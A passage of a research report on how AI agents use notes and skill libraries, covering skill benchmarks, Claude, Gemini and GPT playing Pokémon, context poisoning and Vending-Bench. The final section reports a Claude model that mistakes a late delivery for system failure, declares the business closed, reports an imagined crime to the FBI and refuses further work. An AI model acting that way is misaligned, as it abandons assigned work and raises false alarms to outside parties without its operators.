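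Ordinary public skills would probably help less, because Li and colleagues chose theirs from the best quarter of the public collection. Even these lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by prescribing a heavier method than the task needed.

Skills written by the models had the opposite effect. In this test, one session of the agent wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives the pass rates.

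| Model and harness | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues inspected the records of selected runs and found several causes. In ten of twelve records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the new skills. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. Some skills also contained mistakes stated with confidence. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a conversion script, and both attempts produced a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed that task's checking program to also accept the millimetre reading, so the example is better evidence that an agent readily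 follows its own skill than that the skill was wrong.

The size of the loss depends on the test. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports an average loss of 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model on an earlier version of the benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and skills changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains. Both figures provide little evidence about skills that an agent derives from experience. The agent was told not to solve the task while writing the skills, so it could not try out a method and keep it only if it worked, as Voyager does.

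### Where a library pays off

*SkillWeaver* gives an agent this kind of practice on websites. GPT-4o explores each site for 160 rounds. In each round, it either attempts a short task, such as identifying a pill by its colour and imprint, or tests a function it has written. A model judges each attempt, and the agent turns successful ones into Python functions. It then runs the functions with sample inputs and fixes any errors. When the agent later works on a real task, a separate selection step removes functions that are irrelevant or cannot run on the current page.

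Zheng and colleagues compared the success rates of the same agent with and without these functions.

| Tasks | Model | Without functions | With functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812 tasks on five simulated sites | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| 812 tasks on five simulated sites | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| 57 tasks on four live sites | GPT-4o | 40.2% | 56.2% |

On the live sites, the improvement is about nine more tasks completed out of 57. GPT-4o-mini benefited from functions that GPT-4o had written, so a stronger model's practice can help a weaker one. Exploration takes 160 rounds for every site, which is worthwhile only if the agent has enough work to do there. A change to the site can also break the functions.

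Skill libraries suit websites better than they suited the mathematics problems. Many tasks on a site involve the same searches, menus and forms, and their layout may be new to the model. The agent can also check a function by running it. Voyager had similar advantages because many of its tasks needed the same tools and materials, and the game showed whether a program had worked.

The functions did not help everywhere. On a car-buying site, they brought the agent to the right page in four of nine tasks, but it failed at the last steps and its success rate stayed at 11.1%. On a recipe site, the agent had a function that searched by type of dish but did not recognise that it could use this to find a hamburger recipe. In another task, it chose the right function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" as the search term, which returned no recipes.

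## Claude playing Pokémon Red from its notes

An agent playing an adventure game depends more on its notes than on stored procedures. A stored procedure, such as a function that fills in a website's search form, is useful when the agent repeats a task, but much of what a player has to remember in an adventure game matters only once or twice, such as which floors of a building it has searched or which switch opened which door. The best-known case is Claude Plays Pokémon, a public Twitch stream that began in February 2025. Successive Claude models attempted the game for fifteen months before one finished it.

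Pokémon Red came out for the Game Boy in 1996. The player explores towns, caves and buildings, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. With all eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, a cave full of puzzles, and go on to the final battles. An average person takes about 26 hours to finish the game.

According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025), David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, started the project around June 2024 to see how Claude handles very long tasks. In the early days, leaving the starting house and finding the professor who hands out the first Pokémon counted as notable progress. Hershey tried again with each major model and saw the first "signs of life" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model shown on the public stream. BGR (2025) quoted him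 describing a model playing "entirely on its own". No person chose Claude's moves, but the harness gave it considerable help.

### Screenshots, buttons and a knowledge base

In the first public version, Claude received a screenshot after each action. The harness also gave it text listing the character's coordinates, money and items, and the health of each Pokémon, all read from the game's memory. Hershey added this text because Claude often misread the pixel graphics. An overlay showed which squares the character could walk on. Claude wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then called one of three tools. One pressed buttons, another edited the notes, and the third, the navigator, walked the character to a chosen square on the screen.

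When the conversation grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary that Claude wrote, but kept the notes unchanged. After each replacement, a second model, the critic, read the notes and pointed out contradictions, outdated entries and gaps.

Hershey has changed the harness often since then. Joshua Levine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted part of Hershey's list of changes for Claude Opus 4.5. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) and its comments describe later changes. Julian Bradshaw edited the post, and a friend of his who follows the stream wrote most of it.

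| Change to the harness | Help for the model |
|---|---|
| The navigator can cross water and avoids tiles that spin or teleport the character (Opus 4.5) | More |
| The harness waits for a spinning character to stop before it takes the screenshot (Opus 4.5) | More |
| No critic model | Less |
| No hints for understanding the graphics, and less general advice in the prompt | Less |
| Fewer limits on memory files and button presses | More freedom, less protection from mistakes |
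| A tool for zooming in on part of the screen (Opus 4.7) | More |
| A tool for storing screenshots and looking at them again (Opus 4.7) | More |
| Several presses of the A button in one step during dialogues and menus (Opus 4.7) | More |

Nobody appears to have run an older model in the newest harness, so the effect of these changes is a matter of opinion. One commenter thought the extra button presses helped more than the zoom tool because they let Claude escape random battles in fewer steps, which left more of the context window for the puzzles.

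### Thirty-one files and ten

Hershey's project also let Anthropic compare how its models take notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files and was still in the second town. It had used its memory as a transcript of what characters in the game said. Two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar-like Pokémon. One entry reads, "Caterpie is a caterpillar Pokémon that does not have poison," which is correct but gives the player almost nothing to act on.

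At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had won three badges and had 10 files sorted into directories. One file held lessons from the model's failures, such as "Gen 1 Bag Limit: 20 items max. Toss unneeded TMs before dungeons." (A TM is an item that teaches a Pokémon a new move.) A player who ignores this may reach an important item with no room to carry it. Another entry records that a basement wall is solid along twenty squares, so the agent doesn't have to test it again. Voyager's library kept only programs that worked, so it could not have stored that entry.

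The better notes probably helped Opus 4.6, but it is unclear how much, because Anthropic describes one run of each model and does not say whether both used the same harness. Better play may also have led to better notes. An agent stuck in the second town has little to write down except what the townspeople tell it, while one that reaches mazes and gym battles has failures to learn from.

Well-organized notes can also be wrong. Opus 4.6 recorded the wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID". If it had misread the screen when it tested the wall, that entry would have kept it from finding the way through for as long as it relied on its notes.

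### The runs, obstacle by obstacle

An agent can get stuck because its notes are missing or wrong, because it cannot make out what is on the screen, or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it sees and remembers. The next table sorts the main obstacles by cause, as far as viewers' accounts of the runs allow.

| Obstacle | Model | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon | Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning, which led it to delete its notes |
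| Silph Co. | Opus 4.5 | Vision and reasoning |
| Safari Zone | Opus 4.5 | Reasoning, which good notes later made up for |
| Cinnabar Mansion | Opus 4.5 | Reasoning, with the mistakes copied into the notes |
| Victory Road | Opus 4.6 | Vision or reasoning (viewers disagree), and a deleted note |
| Victory Road | Opus 4.7 | Reasoning, but the model got through |

Mt. Moon is a cave early in the game. On its third run, Sonnet 3.7 escaped from it by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a Pokémon Center, where Pokémon recover. According to Engadget, Claude then wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon. Of the four places where an agent can lose a fact, this was a failure of storage. It began with Claude's mistaken belief about where it was, since deleting the notes would have been sensible if it had really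 made it through.

The next four models got no further in the story than Sonnet 3.7. Viewers noticed that the early models wrote notes diligently but seldom seemed to consult them. Opus 4.5 was much better at using its notes. If it did something once and wrote down how, it could usually do it again.

Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office building with many floors, after 29,000 steps. To get through it, a player needs the Card Key, which lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*. It treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them, even though the harness put a small label on each. When it did notice the key, it often mistook the item for an unimportant character. It checked the same floors for weeks, partly because the building was too large for it to keep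 track of. Then, on one visit, it picked up the key for no obvious reason.

Better search records would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse. If Opus 4.5 had crossed off every floor it had searched, it would have crossed off the floor where it walked past the key.

Opus 4.5's notes worked best in the Safari Zone, a nature park. Viewers had expected it to be the hardest part of the game, but Opus 4.5 used its notes to search it systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps. It found Surf, a move for crossing water, but left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player exchanges for Strength, a move for pushing boulders. It had mentioned the Gold Teeth earlier but still ignored them. Victory Road is impassable without Strength, so Opus 4.5 eventually had to go back, and it used its notes to find the right place quickly. The notes had preserved this information for more than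 100,000 steps, during which Opus 4.5 had also finished the Cinnabar Mansion.

In the Cinnabar Mansion, pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others, so the player has to work out which switch affects which barrier. Opus 4.5 could not do this and kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes. It took 112,000 steps, spread over months, to find the key it needed, and the post implies that it did so by chance. Together with Silph Co., the mansion took about 162,000 steps, more than five times as many as all the earlier parts of the game combined.

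Claude's original failure in the mansion was a reasoning error, but false notes can prolong such an error. An agent that forgets what a switch does has to press it again, while an agent that has written down the wrong effect may see no reason to test it. Compaction has probably also removed the observations that would expose the mistake. It is unclear how many of the 112,000 steps were due to false notes, because the post does not separate new mistakes from old ones that Claude reread.

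In Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor. Two weeks after Opus 4.5 arrived there, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but then got stuck for months.

The viewers disagree about the reason. According to the post, Opus 4.6 could not see the switches and solved the first puzzle by pushing a boulder onto every tile it could reach. A commenter who had also watched the run describes mainly a failure of reasoning. In the commenter's account, Opus 4.6 did see that one tile looked different but usually dismissed it as an item or decoration, and it rarely looked for the target before pushing the boulder.

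The same commenter recalls that Opus 4.6 once noted what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles until Claude deleted the note while tidying its files. If this is right, it is a clear failure of storage. It also complicates the comparison of 31 files with 10. Pruning keeps notes short enough to use, but the model has to judge what it will need later, and a switch's appearance may not seem important.

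Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches without the zoom tool that Hershey had added. It also wrote down its solutions to the boulder puzzles and used them to solve the same puzzles again quickly. But it did not always use what it had recorded. In one puzzle, both its notes and its stored screenshots showed a switch to the left, yet it took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

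The new model also gave up more readily on approaches that weren't working. This got it out of loops, but it sometimes abandoned a place it could have finished. For example, it left a dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights up caves, although the harness already marked the walkable squares. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, couldn't work out where to use the Card Key, and solved the problem only after leaving and returning.

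Luck also played a part. When confused, earlier Claude models had often used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles. To make room in its bag, Opus 4.7 threw away the item that teaches Dig, so it never had a Pokémon that could use the move. One viewer thinks Dig would merely have delayed Opus 4.7, because it could quickly repeat solved puzzles from its notes.

### Step counts and viewers' memories

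Most of these details come from enthusiasts who watched the stream, not from a systematic study of the logs. Each model usually had one full run, and the account of the deleted note about the switch comes from a single commenter's memory.

Step counts are hard to compare across models because a step can contain different amounts of play. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step than earlier models, and a commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, despite using fewer steps. The drop from about 200,000 steps with Opus 4.5 to 30,000 with Opus 4.6 is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but part of it may be chance, because Opus 4.5 spent most of its steps in two buildings and got out of the first almost by accident.

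Finishing the game is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), a viewer's account of the first runs, points out that random button presses can eventually finish Pokémon Red. The game stores the badges, the items and the character's position, so an agent keeps its progress even if it forgets how it got there, which few other jobs allow. The account attributes Claude's early troubles mainly to poor goals, priorities and attention, which better notes would not necessarily fix.

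### The walkthroughs in the training data

Claude also learned about the game in training. Pokémon Red is among the most thoroughly described video games on the internet, and large language models are trained on many walkthroughs, or step-by-step guides to finishing it. Hershey told Engadget that Claude could name the gym leaders in the order the player meets them. Later models also recalled the outline of the plot and the approximate locations of important moves and cave exits.

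This knowledge partly replaces the notes an agent would need in an unfamiliar task. An agent that remembers from training which town comes next does not need to write it down. The knowledge explains less about where Claude got stuck, because the models knew little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. It also does not easily explain why Opus 4.7 succeeded and Opus 4.5 did not, since both could draw on the walkthroughs.

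In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. The harness gave it no maps, navigation help or information from the game's memory. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. If the run was typical, this is good evidence that the model's vision had improved. The announcement does not give the number of steps or attempts, state the cost, or describe the notes that Fable 5 kept during the game.

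*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an attempt by Qingze Hu, a hobbyist, to repeat the beginning of that run in July 2026. Hu wrote a harness that gives the model one screenshot per step, a tool for pressing buttons and a page of notes. The harness compacts the conversation every 20 steps and includes the notes in every prompt. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 steps, so it confirms only the first part of Anthropic's claim.

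The log shows that the model recalled the game's plot even though Hu had instructed it not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon. At step 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" in the next town. The game did not mention this item until step 219.

In an earlier test of Hu's harness, a small model running on his own computer wrote a false note, "All movement directions fail." It relied on the note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 steps, until Hu gave up on the run. He instructed the model in the prompt to treat notes as past guesses and test them again.

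### Letting the model decide what to write

Hu later noticed that his prompt told the model to record its location, objective, team and lessons learned. He acknowledges in *Further optimizing the vision-only harness* that this was a form of help, because he, rather than the model, had designed the notes. He replaced the list with a blank page and a limit of about 1,000 tokens.

*Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) describes the next run, on 7 August. Fable 5 rewrote its notes about as often as before, 61 times compared with 68, but the average version grew from 858 to 1,155 characters. It used the extra space for battle plans, the positions of moves in the menu, a small map of the town and general advice to itself. Throughout the run, the notes wrongly listed the game as Pokémon Ruby, a sister version with a slightly different plot, and the model never checked this.

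The first badge took about 1,110 steps in this run, 38% fewer than in FireRed. Hu credits the fuller notes and his decision to stop advising the model to press only a few buttons at a time. The average rose from 3.34 presses per step to 4.26. If these averages held from the start, the model needed about 21% fewer button presses to reach the first badge, and nearly half of the apparent gain came from pressing more buttons in each step. The two games also have different maps, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rest came from the notes.

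### A game without a walkthrough

Pokémon Team Rocket Edition gives a rough idea of how Fable 5 plays when it does not know the plot. Fans made this game by modifying an official one, and little about it is likely to be in the training data. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* compares 2,000 steps of Team Rocket Edition with the 2,000 steps of FireRed.

| Measure over 2,000 steps | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
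|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model described itself as "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar game, although it updated its notes as often and wrote far more reasoning. It still learned some things during the run. After losing to another character, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. It also worked out that its own character could cross light blue water but not dark blue water.

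But Fable 5 lost track of a Pokémon Center. At step 456, it stood in front of the building, remarked that it looked like a Pokémon Center and walked on. More than 1,100 steps later, a character sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island. Fable 5 wrote down the task and then went back to its starting base. Near the end of the run, its notes still contained guesses about where the building was. Hu's harness puts the notes in every prompt, so retrieval cannot have been the problem. Either the model never recorded the location, or it deleted the location when rewriting the notes.

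This comparison is weak evidence about memorized walkthroughs. It consists of one run of each game, and Hu notes that the fan-made game starts in a much harder maze. He says both runs used the same harness, but he had changed the rules for notes and button presses between them, and it is unclear which rules the second run used. The model also knew a good deal about Pokémon in general, so the fan-made game was not wholly unfamiliar. An earlier test provides similar evidence. In Pokémon Crystal, an official game whose plot the model remembered less precisely, Fable 5 failed to cross one early route in 763 steps and three attempts.

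Tests on other games, where agents cannot rely on a memorized plot, give mixed evidence about whether they learn from experience. In the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that a folder of lasting notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of Claude Opus 4.8. This comparison measures the benefit of notes more directly than the Pokémon runs do, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the underlying scores. Epoch AI had Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play another card game, Earthborne Rangers, 30 times each. None of them improved with practice, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

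## Gemini and GPT playing Pokémon, and false entries in the notes

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red, the sister version. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built the harness and showed the run on Twitch. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) analyses his runs and describes how false statements in an agent's own notes can misdirect its play for a long time.

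### What Gemini's harness supplied

Claude and Gemini both received screenshots with text taken from the game's memory, and both had a second model that criticised their play. Zhang's harness gave more help with maps, routes and puzzles.

| Function | Claude's harness (first public version) | Gemini's harness (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Walkable squares on the current screen | A text map of every explored tile, with its type, its exits and a count of visits |
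| Routes | A tool that walks the character to a chosen square on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes, usually up to 50 actions long |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | Another copy of Gemini, instructed in how the boulders move |
| Memory | Files that Claude writes, and a summary | A summary every 100 turns, a shorter version of all summaries every 1,000 turns, and a list of goals |
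| Critic | Reads the notes after each summary | Reads the same context as the player every 25 turns |

Gemini's harness kept a map and automatically counted Gemini's visits to each tile. Claude had to track this kind of information in its notes, such as which floors of Silph Co. it had already searched. The harness filled in the map from the game itself, so it did not depend on the model's guesses. Gemini wrote the goals, however, and these could be wrong.

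Zhang changed the harness during the first run whenever Gemini had trouble. He added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road by itself and was making slow progress on the others. He describes his interventions on his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, as general help with reasoning rather than directions for particular places. He also warns against ranking the models by the streams, because the models have different tools and information. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon*, a forum post written during the first run, put Gemini at about 68,000 actions and Claude at about 215,000, but pointed to Gemini's more detailed labels and text map as an important difference.

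### The completed runs

Gemini took 813 hours to finish the game the first time. A second run, which began on 22 May 2025 with the finished harness, took 406.5 hours, often quoted as 406. Gemini needed 17 attempts to get the required items from the Safari Zone in the first run and 5 in the second. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the harness, because Zhang also used a newer version of the model and a different prompt. The harness was not enough without a strong model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, often failed to find even simple routes with it.

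GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, according to August 2025 press coverage cited in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). Its harness supplied screenshots, the character's location and tile colours, and GPT-5 kept its own small map, a list of goals and a notepad. The step count is not comparable with Claude's or Gemini's because each project counts steps differently.

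Gemini 3 Pro finished a Pokémon game in 173 hours, and Karten and colleagues list it among the models that have completed Pokémon Crystal. Zhang raced it against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Crystal (*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*). Gemini 3 Pro reasoned better, but misreading the screen remained a leading cause of failure. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash later finished Crystal and Emerald.

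According to viewers, Gemini also finished Pokémon Blue around March 2026 without the text map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, or the data on which tiles were passable. It could still write Python programs to find routes, so it had to build some of the tools Zhang had previously supplied.

### The search for the Tea

In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original games. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the versions, concluded at several points that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. Gemini must eventually have got past the guard, because it finished the game, but Google's team does not explain what ended the search.

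The team calls a severe form of this problem "context poisoning", in which false information about the game appears in many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries. It can take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, a guard was blocking an entrance, and Gemini proposed walking into a house and out again in the hope that he would move. In another, like Claude in Mt. Moon, Gemini deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, losing half its money, instead of trying to walk out.

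*Gemini 2.5* contains no step-by-step log of such a case, but the design of the harness suggests how the error spreads. Suppose that Gemini writes "find the Tea" in its goal list at turn 40. It then reads this goal before every action and plans its route accordingly. At turn 100, the harness replaces the recent actions with a summary, which may list the Tea as still missing. At turn 1,000, the harness condenses ten such summaries into a shorter text, which may omit the reason for the search. If it does, Gemini cannot tell whether a character in the game asked for the Tea or whether the idea came from its training.

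The critic would have read this context 40 times in 1,000 turns. But it saw the same goals and summaries as the player and was a copy of the same model, with the same mixed-up knowledge of the games. Such a critic can judge whether the agent's plan for getting the Tea is sensible without checking that the Tea exists. Google's team attributes some of the fixations to the critic's advice.

In context poisoning, the agent writes down a false statement, the file keeps it, the harness retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The agent goes wrong even though every part of the memory works, which distinguishes context poisoning from the four ways of losing a fact described at the start of this report.

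### Why a false goal is harder to correct than a false perception

If Gemini mistakes a wall for a door and walks into it, the character does not move, and the next screenshot and position reading both contradict the mistake. A false goal, such as finding the Tea, is harder to detect, because searching a building and not finding the Tea is also what Gemini would expect if the Tea were somewhere else. It could search every building it knows of and still conclude that it had not yet reached the right one.

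The goal also determines what evidence the agent sees. An agent looking for the Tea has little reason to visit a vending machine, where it could buy a drink that would get it past the guard. A goal also stays on the list until the agent decides to remove it, whereas a new screenshot replaces the old one every turn.

Correcting the list may not be enough, because the summaries can contain the same claim. As an illustration, suppose that the claim stands in three places and that the agent has an 80% chance of correcting each one, independently of the others. The probability that it corrects all three is

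0.8^3 ≈ 0.51, or about 51%.

In the other half of cases, at least one false copy remains, and the agent may read it and put the goal back on the list. In Zhang's harness, an old summary could stay in the context for hundreds of turns until the next condensation.

Some false perceptions last just as long, as when Opus 4.5 kept overlooking the Card Key because walking past it didn't reveal the error. How long a false belief lasts depends on whether the agent's next actions test it. Gemini once got stuck on a slope where the harness could not press buttons fast enough to free the character. It tried walking, an Escape Rope and the move Dig, saw each one fail at once, and after four hours escaped with Fly, a move that carries the player to a town. Gemini could not have learned this solution from a walkthrough, because the situation cannot arise in normal play. It could rule out wrong answers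 because the game responded clearly to each attempt.

For the second run, Zhang instructed Gemini to play as someone new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google's team thinks this worked at least in part, because Gemini avoided several of the earlier confusions. The instruction may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points. Such an instruction addresses only false beliefs from training, and an agent can still misread something during the run and record the mistake in its notes.

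### Repeated actions in a long context

Gemini 2.5 Pro can process more than a million tokens, so Zhang could have kept far more of the run in the context window. But when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. Google's team calls this observation anecdotal and links it to context poisoning. The model may continue the pattern in a long record of failed attempts, even though the record also shows that they failed.

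In the team's benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on longer texts. On LOFT, which tests retrieval from long texts, it scored 87.0% with texts of up to about 128,000 tokens and 69.8% with a million. On MRCR-V2, which the team uses to measure reasoning over long texts, its score fell from 58.0% to 16.4%. Amodei has suggested that a long context could replace much learning on the job, but that depends on models using the long context well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. These figures are from 2025 and don't show how well current models use long contexts.

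### The PokéAgent Challenge

All of these runs combine a model with a harness, so it is hard to tell how much either one contributed to the result. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 from the same basic Claude harness, found that success depended heavily on the tools supplied. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues set up the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, partly to make such comparisons fairer. They describe each system by the information it receives, its tools, memory, feedback on its decisions and any extra training of the model.

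The challenge has two tracks. In the Battling Track, agents fight each other in matches of roughly 20 to 100 turns, and programs trained or built specifically for battles beat the language models. The Speedrunning Track is a closer test of long play. An agent starts a new game of Pokémon Emerald and has to defeat the first gym leader as fast as possible, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so a slow model loses time even if its decisions are good.

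The organisers ran five language models in the same harness, in which a central agent plans the route, calls on helpers for battles and puzzles, and stores discoveries in a searchable knowledge base. Six of the 22 teams that entered the track reached the end. The table gives selected times.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner in the study | 18 minutes |
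| Heatz, a network trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40 minutes |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, a network trained by trial and error | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys, the fastest team using a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest, using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
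| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 used the same harness, so the gap between them comes from the models, though it reflects their speed as well as their decisions. The harness also had a large effect. Without one, language models made practically no progress. The programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also did badly, even though the organisers gave them tools for reading the game's state and finding routes. These agents often made wrong assumptions about how far they had got in the game.

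Karten and colleagues conclude that long play needs robust long-term memory and detailed plans that the agent keeps revising. But they did not test memory separately. The programming harnesses had only the context window for memory, but they also lacked the organisers' helpers for reviewing decisions, so either difference could explain the result. One entry, Deepest, suggests that an agent can complete a run of this length without long-term memory. It kept its memory notes for only the latest ten turns of conversation and still finished in 649 actions, the fewest of any team. It had a guidebook with instructions for each milestone, so it could work out what to do next without keeping its own record.

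The organisers' harness has two helpers that could catch false entries like Gemini's. One independently checks whether the agent has completed an objective before it moves on. The other compares the agent's situation with map data from the game when the agent is stuck, so unlike Gemini's critic, it uses evidence from outside the agent's own account. Karten and colleagues do not report how often either helper corrected an error. They found that access to Pokémon wikis sometimes made play worse, because the agent retrieved contradictory information or advice for a different version of the game, much as Gemini had recalled the Tea from a remake. They left the wikis out of their baselines.

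The paper also describes "memory corruption cascades" in Claude models, which followed wrong paths for long periods once false information had entered the context. It reports that GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days, while Gemini models kept switching between conflicting goals. The organisers give no counts for these patterns, and Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro makes it unlikely that false entries are a weakness particular to Claude.

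## Vending-Bench, a simulated business run for months

Running a vending machine requires an agent to remember much less than playing a Pokémon game does. The same few jobs come round every week: ordering snacks, filling the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI testing company Andon Labs, simulated such a business to find out whether agents can keep doing easy things for months. Their company also has agents run real shops. Every model they tested in the simulation went badly off course in some runs, usually when a delivery arrived a few hours later than the agent expected.

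### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with 12 slots. It finds wholesalers through a web search and emails them. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. To order, the agent sends a list of products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number. The goods reach its storage a few days later. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving goods into the machine.

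GPT-4o also generates a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity for each product. The elasticity determines how much sales fall as the price rises. If a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by about 30%, to seven cans. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise. The agent has to infer these patterns from its morning sales reports.

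Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts cash, money still in the machine and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of the run, and older text drops out without a summary. To make up for this, the agent has a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store for labeled facts, and a database that searches stored texts by embedding.

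### Average and worst runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same task for five hours.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
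| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 |

Any result below $500 is a loss, and every model's worst run ended below that. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged above $500 only because one run went well. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run.

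The human played for only 67 simulated days and made about $5.14 a day. The o3-mini runs lasted at least 86 days on average, so that model made at most $4.73 a day and ranked above the human only because it had more time. Sonnet made more than the human per day as well as in total. One attempt cannot show how much people's results vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely no matter how many times they played.

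In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's stock and average sales and noticed that its sales rose at weekends, which the human had missed. It also ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of restocking from storage, so part of its high net worth was unsold stock. Notes contributed little to these results. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries on the scratchpad and never reread them, although writing them may have helped it reason.

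### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered goods and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, and the storage was still empty, so the second agent reported errors. The agent could have waited a few hours and tried again.

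The agent treated the errors as a breakdown of the whole system. It also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. At message 190, it was searching for emergency contacts. It then wrote to an executive team about an imminent "critical business failure", looked for a support department that did not exist, and at message 245 announced that it was closing the business.

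The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging $2 a day. The charge was a sign that the business was still open, but the agent took it as evidence of theft and at message 359 reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, the agent replied that the business was dead and that its assets now belonged to the FBI. It did no more work in the remaining 680 or so messages, although by its own count it still had $476.

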